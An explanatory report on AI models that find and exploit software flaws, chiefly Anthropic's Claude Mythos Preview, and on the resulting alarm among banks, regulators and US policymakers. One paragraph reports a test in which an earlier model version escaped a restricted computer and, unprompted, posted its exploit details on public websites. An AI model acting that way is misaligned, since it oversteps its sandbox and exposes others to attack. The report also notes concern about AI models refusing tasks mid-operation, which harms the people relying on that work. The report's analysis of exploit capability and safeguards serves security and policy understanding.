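# AI-found software vulnerabilities, the alarm in banking and Trump's May 2026 AI order

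## Software vulnerabilities, banks and federal AI policy before April 2026

In April and May 2026, two American companies introduced AI models that alarmed governments and banks with their ability to find and attack weaknesses in software. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but kept it from general release. A month later, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security workers. US officials warned bank chiefs about such models. The White House drafted an executive order under which developers could show them early to the government, and then to chosen operators of critical infrastructure such as banking, hospitals, power and water. President Donald Trump postponed signing the order on 21 May and signed a shorter version on 2 June.

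The fear was that attackers with such a model might find and use flaws faster than anyone could repair them. Whether that fear is reasonable depends a good deal on how repair works and on the state of the banks and the federal government before the models arrived.

### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do something its owner does not allow, such as hand over customers' files. Most are ordinary programming mistakes, and large programs contain many that nobody has noticed. A typical example is the flaw that led to the 2017 theft of data from Equifax, an American credit-reporting company.

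In February 2017 a security researcher found the flaw in Apache Struts, free software that many companies use to build websites, and reported it privately to the developers. Until then it was a zero-day, meaning the developers did not know about it, so no fix existed. Researchers report flaws privately so that developers can write a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability, before attackers learn where to look. Apache released the patch on 7 March. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, lists the flaw as CVE-2017-5638. Security staff call any entry in the catalogue a CVE.

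Publication also helped attackers. A patch shows that a hole exists and roughly where it is, but protects only those who install it. The Department of Homeland Security warned Equifax on 8 March, and the company's own rules gave staff 48 hours to install the patch. Nobody installed it on the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit records. Attackers had found the site by 10 March. They began copying data in May, and by the time Equifax noticed at the end of July, they had the personal details of about 147 million people.

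Until a patch exists, a defender can do little except limit how far an intruder could get. After its release, the defender is responsible for any delay in installing it. Equifax had still not installed the patch when the theft began, more than two months after its release.

To do harm with a software flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working attack that uses the flaw. Writing one is a separate skill from finding the flaw. Many flaws can only crash a program. Modern operating systems make it harder to do more than that, and an intruder who gets past their defenses must still cross the rest of the network to reach anything valuable. So the number of flaws an AI model has found is a poor measure of the damage it could do. Developers can often repair a flaw without seeing an exploit for it, though a working exploit helps show which repairs are urgent. Owners still install fixes system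 by system, at their own pace, and a model that finds flaws easily does not by itself speed this up, whoever uses it.

### Why banks are exposed

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises 961 banks that hold about two thirds of all US bank assets. The OCC sent its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) to Congress in June 2026, after the alarm had begun, but most of the weaknesses it describes are old.

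The most obvious problem is age. Some banks have trouble keeping up with new technology while they maintain systems from earlier decades, and examiners have raised concerns about patch management and "end-of-life" products, which their makers no longer support. A newly found flaw in such a product may never be patched, in which case the bank can only replace the system or isolate it. Before Anthropic's Mythos was publicly known, the OCC cited a recent incident involving access to a firewall as a reminder to manage ageing equipment, according to regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025).

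Banks also share software and suppliers. Of the 961 banks, 695 have less than $1 billion in assets, and small banks often depend on outside firms for technology they could not build themselves. Regulators examine these firms' services, including the processing of deposits, loans and payments. A flaw in one supplier's product can affect many banks at once, and the banks cannot write the patch themselves. The OCC notes that attackers increasingly target software that many organisations share. Three federal regulators jointly examine the most important suppliers for this reason, but examination is slow. The OCC conducts a full examination of a bank every 12 to 18 months, while attackers took three days to find Equifax's unpatched site.

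Banks also have difficulty taking systems offline for repairs, because card payments, cash machines and instant transfers run day and night. A bank has to fit repairs into short maintenance windows or switch customers to a second system while it works on the first. Regulators appear to tolerate little interruption. Under federal rules, a supplier must alert its client banks as soon as possible if an incident has seriously disrupted their services, or probably will, for four hours or more.

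A hasty patch can itself interrupt service. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, some of them at banks. That December the OCC called it critical for banks and their suppliers to test software updates before installing them and to roll them out in phases. It also asked for "timely vulnerability patch management" (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Both demands are sensible, but they conflict because a bank remains exposed to a publicly known flaw while it tests the patch. A bank can test each patch properly when flaws arrive slowly and steadily, but a surge would force it to choose between skipping tests and leaving flaws unpatched.

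It is hard to judge how bad this was in practice, because the OCC did not publish the number of banks whose patching worried its examiners or how many days they took. It also credits banks with heavy spending on security. The attacks it lists mostly use publicly known vulnerabilities, weak logins and stolen passwords, so zero-days were not the sector's main problem. The OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective* (2026), published in May 2026, added that AI allows "rapid vulnerability discovery and exploitation", but the defences it recommended were still stronger logins and prompt patching.

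### What the federal government could do

The federal government had few ways of learning about a dangerous model early, and none designed to delay one. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later, he ordered agencies to review what they had done under Biden's order and undo anything that hindered American AI development.

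Voluntary testing of AI models continued at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office that began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in August 2024 to give its staff access to new models before release, and late that year the staff tested one model from each company, partly for skill at cyberattacks. But CAISI could not require a developer to submit a model or delay a release, and the arrangement gave banks no access.

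The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps companies defend themselves, lost about a third of its staff, roughly a thousand people, in 2025. CISA now sends out warnings like the one Equifax received in 2017, and it pays for the CVE catalogue. In April 2025 the contract to run the catalogue came within a day of lapsing before CISA extended it. Any surge in newly found flaws would add work for both CISA and the people who run the catalogue.

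The Treasury had just finished a project on AI in finance. Nextgov's *New Treasury initiative targets improved cyber risk management for AI tools* traces it to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which led to a working group of bank executives and regulators. In February 2026 the Treasury began to publish the group's six sets of guidance. The first two, described in American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks*, were a glossary of AI terms and a framework for managing risk. The framework is a version of general federal guidance from 2023, adapted for finance. A bank fills in a questionnaire about how far it has adopted AI, then picks suitable controls from a list of 230. The controls include keeping an inventory of AI systems, checking how suppliers handle data, and having a way to shut down a system that misbehaves.

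The glossary was optional, and the Treasury described the whole series as a base for the use of AI in finance rather than a set of strict requirements. More importantly, the framework dealt only with AI that banks themselves run, covering problems such as a lending model that goes wrong or a chatbot that leaks data. A bank could have met all 230 objectives and still have had an unpatched server. Two months later, officials warned the bank chiefs that outsiders could use AI to attack ordinary bank software, which might have no AI in it.

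### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the same weeks, the government was trying to cut ties with the company whose warning it would soon pass on to the banks. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed background facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most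 of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing law.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, a designation in procurement law for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage government systems. Hegseth also raised the possibility of instead declaring the company essential to national security and compelling it to serve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

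That Friday afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. PBS NewsHour's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (2026) noted that the designation could keep military suppliers from working with the company. Agencies got six months to phase the products out. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) pointed out that Hegseth had not explained why a supply chain risk could stay on classified networks that long.

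Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had applied the label under two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company on 26 March. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) blocked Trump's ban and one of the two designations while the case went on, but left the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. In Washington, a federal appeals court declined to suspend the other designation on 8 April, a day after Mythos Preview became public. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and promised to move quickly. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the two rulings together meant Anthropic could not have Pentagon contracts but could keep working with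 other agencies, which included the Treasury.

The courts later reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair hearing first. The government's lawyers had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models of its kind. Their remaining argument was distrust of a company that had, in their words, behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin countered that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and that officials were now discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

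The Washington court upheld the remaining designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found no retaliation and thought it reasonable to worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of an operation. Lin found that Anthropic could not technically enforce its terms on the military's version of Claude or see how the military used it, which makes it hard to argue that the company itself would shut the model down. The findings do not rule out the model refusing a task because of its training.

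Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant the request, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

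## 7 April 2026: what Anthropic reported about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, while its lawsuits against the Pentagon were still running, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Like the company's earlier models, it is a general-purpose AI model. Staff had used an early version since 24 February, also the day Hegseth set his deadline over military use. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to attack software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) attributed its skill at this to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. They all work for Anthropic, and nearly all the evidence published that day came from the company itself.

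### Thousands of flaws, few of them public

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Most of the thousands may still be in less prominent programs.

The best-known example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a free operating system that is famous for its security and runs many firewalls. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could crash it remotely, which can take a service offline but does not give access to its files. Plura notes in *OpenBSD 7.9* that the developers had fixed the flaw with three lines of code on 25 March, two weeks before the announcement, and had labelled the patch a reliability fix. Plura still found the discovery impressive.

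Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play and convert video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to exploit it. Both examples show how much decades of human and automated checking can miss, but neither flaw would be an obvious choice for stealing from a bank.

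Other flaws were more dangerous. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let someone with an ordinary account take complete control of the machine. In FreeBSD, another free operating system, it wrote an exploit that let a stranger take full control of a file server without logging in. It also found a flaw in software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' systems separate, but failed to produce a working exploit for it.

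Anthropic could describe only a handful of cases because over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet. Much of the delay came from Anthropic, which had contractors check each report by hand before sending it to the software's developers, to avoid swamping them. Many developers had probably not heard about their flaws by 7 April. In mid-April the security company VulnCheck found only 40 public CVEs credited to Anthropic's researchers, and only one of them mentioned Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic was sharing the model.

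### Comparison with earlier models

Anthropic's earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues had used Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model before Mythos Preview, to find serious ones almost everywhere they looked. CyberGym, a public test, asks a model to reproduce known flaws from rough descriptions. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of its 1,507 tasks, against 67% for Opus 4.6. That was a solid improvement, but the alarming results came from tests of whether a model could turn a flaw into an exploit.

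One such test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had earlier found in Firefox 147, in the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, patched them in version 148. Anthropic then gave its models the old version and the known flaws, and asked for exploits. Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 and got part of the way in another 29 attempts.

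According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, staff sorted the known crashes into 50 groups and gave the model five attempts at each, or 250 in all. With that total, 181 successes would be a rate of 72%.

Almost all of the 181 successful attempts relied on the same two flaws, which the model kept picking out as the most promising wherever it started. When staff removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Overall, it could use four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, unreliably.

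The test also left out some of Firefox's defences, including its sandbox, a barrier meant to stop hostile code in a web page from reaching the rest of the computer. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay by the security specialist Bruce Schneier and David Lie on Schneier on Security, described the results as "181 usable attacks", which is too strong, because an attacker targeting an ordinary user's browser would also have needed a way out of the sandbox. Anthropic reported that the model had built one browser exploit that escaped the sandbox, by combining four flaws.

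The other, broader comparison used a test that Anthropic regularly runs on about a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Together these have roughly 7,000 entry points, places where a program takes in data from outside. A model gets one attempt at each, and staff grade the worst crash it causes from one to five. Grade one is a simple crash, and grade five means complete control over what the program does next.

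Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each caused between 250 and 275 crashes in the two lowest grades and a single crash at grade three. Mythos Preview caused 595 in the two lowest grades and a handful at grades three and four. It reached grade five on ten fully patched targets.

Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but the model had only one attempt at each, and an attacker targeting a particular program could make thousands of attempts. The model earned roughly twice as many low grades as its predecessor, and ten top grades where its predecessor had earned none. This fits the other results, in which the model was somewhat better at finding flaws and far better at exploiting them.

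The difficulty of writing exploits had protected a lot of flawed software. Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model one evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. This is an anecdote, and they gave no failure rate. If the result is typical, far more people could carry out such attacks.

The model also wrote exploits for flaws that were already public, without help, given only a CVE number and the matching Linux patch. One of the harder exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Such work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks for each flaw. This may be worse for banks than the zero-days, because a bank that spends two weeks testing a patch is relying on attackers needing longer than that to build an exploit from it.

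Outside testers, whom Anthropic did not name, tried an early version on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks used to test multi-step attacks. On a simulated company network with weak security and no defenders, the model completed an attack that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other leading model had done so. The model failed on a range that imitated industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own, a category that does not include large banks.

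### What the checks could establish

To show that the thousands of flaws it reported were real without publishing them, Anthropic paid outside contractors to review some of the reports and published cryptographic hashes of a few.

Reports were filtered automatically before any person saw them. The model worked on an isolated computer, where it could run the program and test suspected flaws. A second copy of the model then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. The search was mostly for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data in the wrong place. Standard tools detect these reliably, so false reports are easy to catch. Carlini and colleagues had sent Mozilla 112 reports from Opus 4.6, and all of them proved real. No tool gives such a clear result for other kinds of flaw, such as a mistake in the logic of a login page.

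The contractors had reviewed 198 reports by 7 April. In 89% of them, they gave the flaw the same severity rating as the model. In 98%, the two ratings were at most one level apart on a scale from low to critical. Anthropic wrote that if the remaining reports were like these, it had over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

A sample of 198 is large enough to estimate the rate of agreement. If Anthropic had drawn it at random, the true rate would probably lie between 85% and 93%. But the company sent the most severe findings to its reviewers first, so the reviewed reports may have differed from the thousands still waiting. And if the contractors saw the model's rating before giving their own, they may sometimes have deferred to it.

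The 89% figure does not measure false alarms either. The main objection in the essay on Schneier on Security was that nobody outside Anthropic knew how often the model had flagged sound code. Other researchers had found that similar models that catch nearly every real flaw also report convincing ones in code that has already been repaired. The high agreement suggests that few of the 198 reports were false, unless Anthropic had removed the false ones before counting. It does not show how many false alarms remained among the unreviewed reports, which somebody would have to sort through by hand.

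Anthropic published hashes of 15 documents, among them exploits for web browsers, a way past a smartphone's lock screen and reports of flaws in cryptography software. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from its hash or, in practice, write a different one with the same hash. Anthropic promised to release each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the developers. Anyone could then recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic had that exact text in April.

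Until Anthropic publishes the documents, readers can't check what is behind the hashes. Carlini and colleagues conceded that the files could have been empty. Even after publication, a matching hash shows when Anthropic had the document, and others still have to test whether the flaw is real. A reader can also learn almost nothing about the total from fifteen documents.

The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covered 1,752 reports that the model had rated high or critical and that people had since checked, nearly all of them at outside security firms. Of these, 90.6% described real flaws, but only 62.4% described flaws that were actually high or critical. The April estimate had therefore overstated severity, since almost three in ten reports described a real flaw that was less dangerous than the model had rated it. Even so, 62.4% of the 6,202 open-source flaws that the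 model had rated high or critical by then is nearly 3,900, so the claim of thousands held up.

Doubts about severity grew as developers gave their own ratings. About five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, used Anthropic's public record to compare Claude's severity ratings with the developers'. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude had called 91.5% high or critical and the developers 51.3%. The comparison leaves out flaws that developers had not yet rated, and Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. But developers know how people use their software, and Anthropic generally defers to them when they disagree about severity.

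By 2 November, almost seven months after the announcement, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws found by Mythos Preview and Anthropic's other models, and had confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed, according to Anthropic (2026). That rate slightly overstates the models' performance because it includes duplicates and real flaws that the developers do not intend to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026, glossary). Developers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them.

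### What a search costs

Carlini and colleagues reported running the model on OpenBSD's code a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, or under $20 a run on average. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but that figure is easy to misuse because it leaves out the cost of the other runs.

The $50 figure is a poor guide to the price of finding a flaw like that, because nobody could know beforehand which of the thousand runs would succeed, and somebody had to pay for them all. If each run had one chance in a thousand of finding the flaw, a thousand runs would find it with a probability of 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Anyone who wanted to be 95% sure would need around 3,000 runs, at a cost of up to $60,000. These estimates are rough, because a single success is too little to establish the odds.

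In another way, $20,000 is too high, because the same runs produced several dozen other findings. If there were 40 others, the average cost was less than $500 per finding, although none was as serious as the first. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, which cost about $10,000 in total, also found several important flaws.

None of these sums includes the cost of the people who check the results, and checking turned out to be the slow part for Anthropic. A defender needs to know whether a flaw is real, how serious it is and how to repair it without breaking something else. An attacker can skip most of that work because they only need an exploit that works. A bank could afford any of these amounts, and so could a well-organised criminal group.

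### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release mainly because the skills that help a defender find and repair a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. It did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block dangerous uses while allowing the rest. It planned to test new safeguards on a less capable Opus model, and hoped eventually to offer models as strong as Mythos Preview to everyone.

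Anthropic also wanted to give defenders a head start. It expected other developers, perhaps including some less careful ones, to reach the same level before long. Carlini and colleagues thought that attackers might gain more from such models in the short run, but that the models would favour defenders in the long run because developers could remove flaws before releasing their software.

Anthropic compared the situation with the arrival of fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge amounts of random data to see whether it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defence. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a fuzzer finds crashes and leaves a human expert to write the exploit, while Mythos Preview's most striking ability was writing exploits itself.

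US law did not require Anthropic to hold the model back, and Anthropic said the decision did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. Its assessment under that policy had covered chemical and biological weapons, models acting against their developers' wishes and the automation of AI research, and had found the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic could therefore have changed its mind at any time, and another developer with a similar model could have released it.

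The model's own behaviour had also caused some concern. In one test, staff put an earlier version on a restricted computer and had a simulated user tell it to break out and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both. Then, without being told to, it posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic saw the most serious incidents of this kind only in earlier versions, and considered the final version its best-behaved model so far. But it thought this version probably also posed the greatest risk from misbehaviour, because a rare lapse by such a capable model could do more damage.

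In their Schneier on Security essay, Schneier and Lie called Anthropic's caution in withholding Mythos Preview responsible, but objected that a private firm was choosing which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. They wanted independent audits, compulsory publication of overall results such as error rates, and paid access for academic researchers. They also doubted that the model was unique, since the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller models that anyone could use. If they were right, withholding the model gave defenders less time than Anthropic hoped.

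### Project Glasswing

Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. Nine of the eleven launch partners it named were technology companies: Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon's cloud business, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network supplier Cisco, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. They could use the model only for security work, searching their own programs and open-source ones. By Anthropic's count, the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May. CP24 (2026) reported in June that the programme would grow to about 200 members.

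Anthropic watched for three kinds of use: work that almost never has a good purpose, such as writing a computer worm; work that sometimes does, such as writing exploits; and looking for flaws, which usually does. In a model for the general public, Anthropic planned to block the first kind and most of the second. For Glasswing partners, it monitored these uses without blocking them, because a defender sometimes needs an exploit to prove that a flaw is dangerous. The arrangement therefore depended heavily on choosing trustworthy partners.

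The company promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, enough for about 5,000 searches at the cost of the OpenBSD one. Some of the credits would go towards repairs, because the model can help write patches as well as find flaws. After the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 for each million tokens (short pieces of text) they fed into the model and $125 for each million it produced. Anthropic also donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source software, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, whose Struts software had contained the Equifax flaw. This was a small share of the money, although the people who maintain free software, often as volunteers, got much of the extra work.

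It made sense to begin with the largest technology companies, because one patch from Microsoft or the Linux developers can protect thousands of organisations, including banks, if they install it. The approach does less for software that only banks use. According to the essay on Schneier on Security, models work best on programs similar to those in their training data. A regional bank's own system is unlikely to be among them, so it is harder to attack with the model alone. But an attacker who knows banking software could supply the missing knowledge, and few of the people defending such systems had access to the model.

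Anthropic asked partners to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. But JPMorganChase was the only bank on the launch list, and the partners had signed confidentiality agreements. According to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, Anthropic later loosened these terms. Until then, JPMorganChase could not formally tell community and regional banks about flaws the model had found in software they all used.

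## April 2026: the warning to bank chiefs and the alarm among financial regulators

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury to discuss it. The public learned of the meeting two days later. Over the next few weeks, financial regulators in Canada, Britain and the euro area issued their own warnings.

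### The meeting at the Treasury

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that five chief executives attended: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Officials had also invited Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase, who could not attend. JPMorganChase was the only bank on the launch list of Project Glasswing, so Anthropic had not named any of the five attendees' banks as partners. Regulators class all six banks as systemically important because trouble at any one of them could damage the wider financial system.

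The guest list and nearly everything known about what the chiefs heard come from people who would not give their names because the talks were private. Bessent and Powell reportedly wanted the banks to know about possible future risks from Mythos and similar models, and to take precautions. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) cites separate sources who said much the same. None of these people described a flaw in a particular bank's systems, a deadline or an order.

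Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was about the financial system and had nothing to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. This is plausible because the administration was investigating Powell at the time, so he had little reason to take its side in an unrelated dispute.

Two officials soon confirmed the meeting publicly. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox News that the bankers were already in town and that Bessent and Powell "went through the cyber risks" with them. He also said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out". Anthropic, however, had attributed the decision to its own lack of reliable safeguards. Hassett gave no terms for any agreement, so it is unclear whether the government had influenced the decision or only approved of it.

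In an interview on 13 April, published as Semafor's *Bessent* (2026), Bessent called the coverage "overdramatized" and denied that he had meant to sound the alarm. He said the chiefs happened to be in Washington, so it was convenient to bring them in and hear their thoughts. OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks* supports part of this account, reporting that the chiefs had come for a board meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which represents the biggest banks. That explains how they could come at short notice, but not why the country's two most senior financial officials wanted to see them that day.

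Bessent's other remarks suggest that he objected more to the tone of the coverage than to its substance. In the same interview, he said both the probability and the severity of cyber risk had increased. The next day he called Mythos a "step function change in abilities", the Miami Herald reported. At a CNBC event that month, he said some banks were better at cybersecurity than others and that he wanted to be able to bring them together to discuss best practice (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

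Bessent's concern also predated Mythos. He had warned in Dallas a few weeks earlier about attacks on banks and payment systems. Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* describes Mythos as adding to pressure he already felt.

### Criticism of the private briefing

In *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, objected that the meeting had produced no rules, written record or public statement. The chiefs left with important information from two top officials but no indication of what they were now legally expected to do with it.

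Shah thought this could hurt the banks in court if one of them later suffered a serious attack, and gave three examples. Under Delaware law, directors can be personally liable if they ignore a clear warning about a central risk to their company, though courts have never decided whether a private talk with the Treasury secretary counts as such a warning. A 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose important cyber risks, and shareholders might argue that a bank's filings left out what its chief had heard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against companies whose security is unreasonable given what they know. This example is the weakest of the three, because the law exempts banks from FTC enforcement and makes bank regulators responsible instead.

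In each case, lawyers would have to reconstruct the meeting from memory and press reports. Bessent's remarks show how hard that could be. A bank that took no action looks negligent if the meeting was an urgent warning, but it may have done nothing wrong if the meeting was a convenient chat about best practice.

Shah proposed that the financial regulators and CISA issue joint guidance on when to call such a meeting, for example when a model is far better than earlier ones at finding flaws in software that banks use. The guidance would also list who must attend, including large energy and healthcare organisations. Officials would have to give attendees a written summary, and each organisation would have to pass it to its board's risk committee and record its response.

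Shah conceded that agencies have reasons to avoid paperwork. Opponents in a lawsuit can demand written records, and a record can limit what officials are able to do the next time. He answered that the banks' lawyers were already writing their own versions, which the agencies could neither see nor correct. That is a good argument for the written summary, the least burdensome of the four parts. But Shah would let the agencies keep the summary confidential, so it would not help the thousands of smaller banks that were not invited.

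### How one model could threaten many banks

An attack on one bank harms its customers and shareholders, but other banks can usually keep operating. Regulators feared that a model like Mythos could help attackers disrupt many banks at once. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world's financial systems, made this argument on 7 May in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026).

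Banks already shared software, cloud services and payment networks before April. In the IMF's view, advanced models changed the risk by greatly reducing the time and cost of finding and exploiting flaws. Attackers are therefore more likely to find weaknesses in widely used systems and strike many institutions at once.

Shared software worries regulators because it can make simultaneous attacks on many banks far more likely. Suppose each of five banks has a 1% chance of a crippling attack in a given year. If the attacks are independent, the chance that all five banks are hit in the same year is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. If all five depend on the same flawed program and an attacker who finds the flaw hits every one of them, the chance is 1%. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, so a supervisor who looked at the banks one by one would see no difference.

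Defenders also have less time. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the supervisory board at the European Central Bank (ECB), said in *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (ECB, 2026) that Mythos could turn a newly released patch into an attack within hours. Banks that install patches once a month would then all be open to attack for most of the month.

Finally, a technical failure can become a financial crisis. A bank that cannot send payments leaves other banks short of money they were expecting. Customers and lenders who do not know which banks are affected may withdraw from all of them. Banks that need cash quickly may have to sell assets cheaply, which lowers the value of the same assets at other banks. Regulators already make banks hold some capital against cyberattacks, but while capital absorbs losses, it cannot restart a payment system.

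Individual banks have too little reason to prevent all this themselves, because a bank pays for its own security but bears only part of the cost if its failure spreads. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a longer IMF paper, mentions "limited private incentives" to manage cyber risk well.

Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, also warned the chair of a parliamentary committee on 9 July that errors and outages from rushed patching could disrupt the financial system even without an attack (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*).

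### Reasons for doubt

When the warnings began, nobody had publicly reported that Mythos had been used to attack a bank. The Next Web's *ECB tells eurozone banks to tighten cyber-security* reported that there was still no known attack of this kind on a European institution. Bailey wrote in July that people seemed to have used such models mainly to find and repair flaws.

None of the examples Anthropic published in April concerned a bank's own systems. Bloomberg found that the closest example was a browser flaw that let a hostile website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. The flaw could expose a customer's account but would not stop a bank from operating.

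Several authorities were also repeating Anthropic's claims about Mythos, so their warnings were not independent confirmation. The IMF's description of what the model could do, even in the hands of non-experts, closely followed what Anthropic had published. Elderson called it a "game-changer" on the basis of the ECB's "current understanding", but acknowledged that banks in the euro area had no access to it. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, provided an early outside check.

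Bailey and the IMF both described limits on the danger. A model that succeeds on a simulated network may still be unable to attack a well-defended bank reliably, and Bailey cited evidence that the best models still struggled to work persistently and undetected. Few people had access to those models, and banks' own specialised software was a harder target.

Bailey also thought the cost of using the models at scale might deter poorer criminals. But the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, estimated in a bulletin that a simulated attack could cost as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek. Such low costs would help attackers only if the attacks succeeded reasonably often.

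An outage also might not cause panic. No bank run followed the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024. But people soon knew the cause, and nobody had stolen money or altered records. An attack that left customers unsure of their balances could still cause panic.

*Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026), from Spain's central bank, Banco de España, gives the doubters a fair reply. It accepts that Mythos might not be much better than its rivals, which would cast doubt on Anthropic's marketing but would also mean that attackers could already get similar tools elsewhere. The banks' shared software and slow repairs were well known before April, but regulators could not know how soon attackers would have a model good enough to exploit them.

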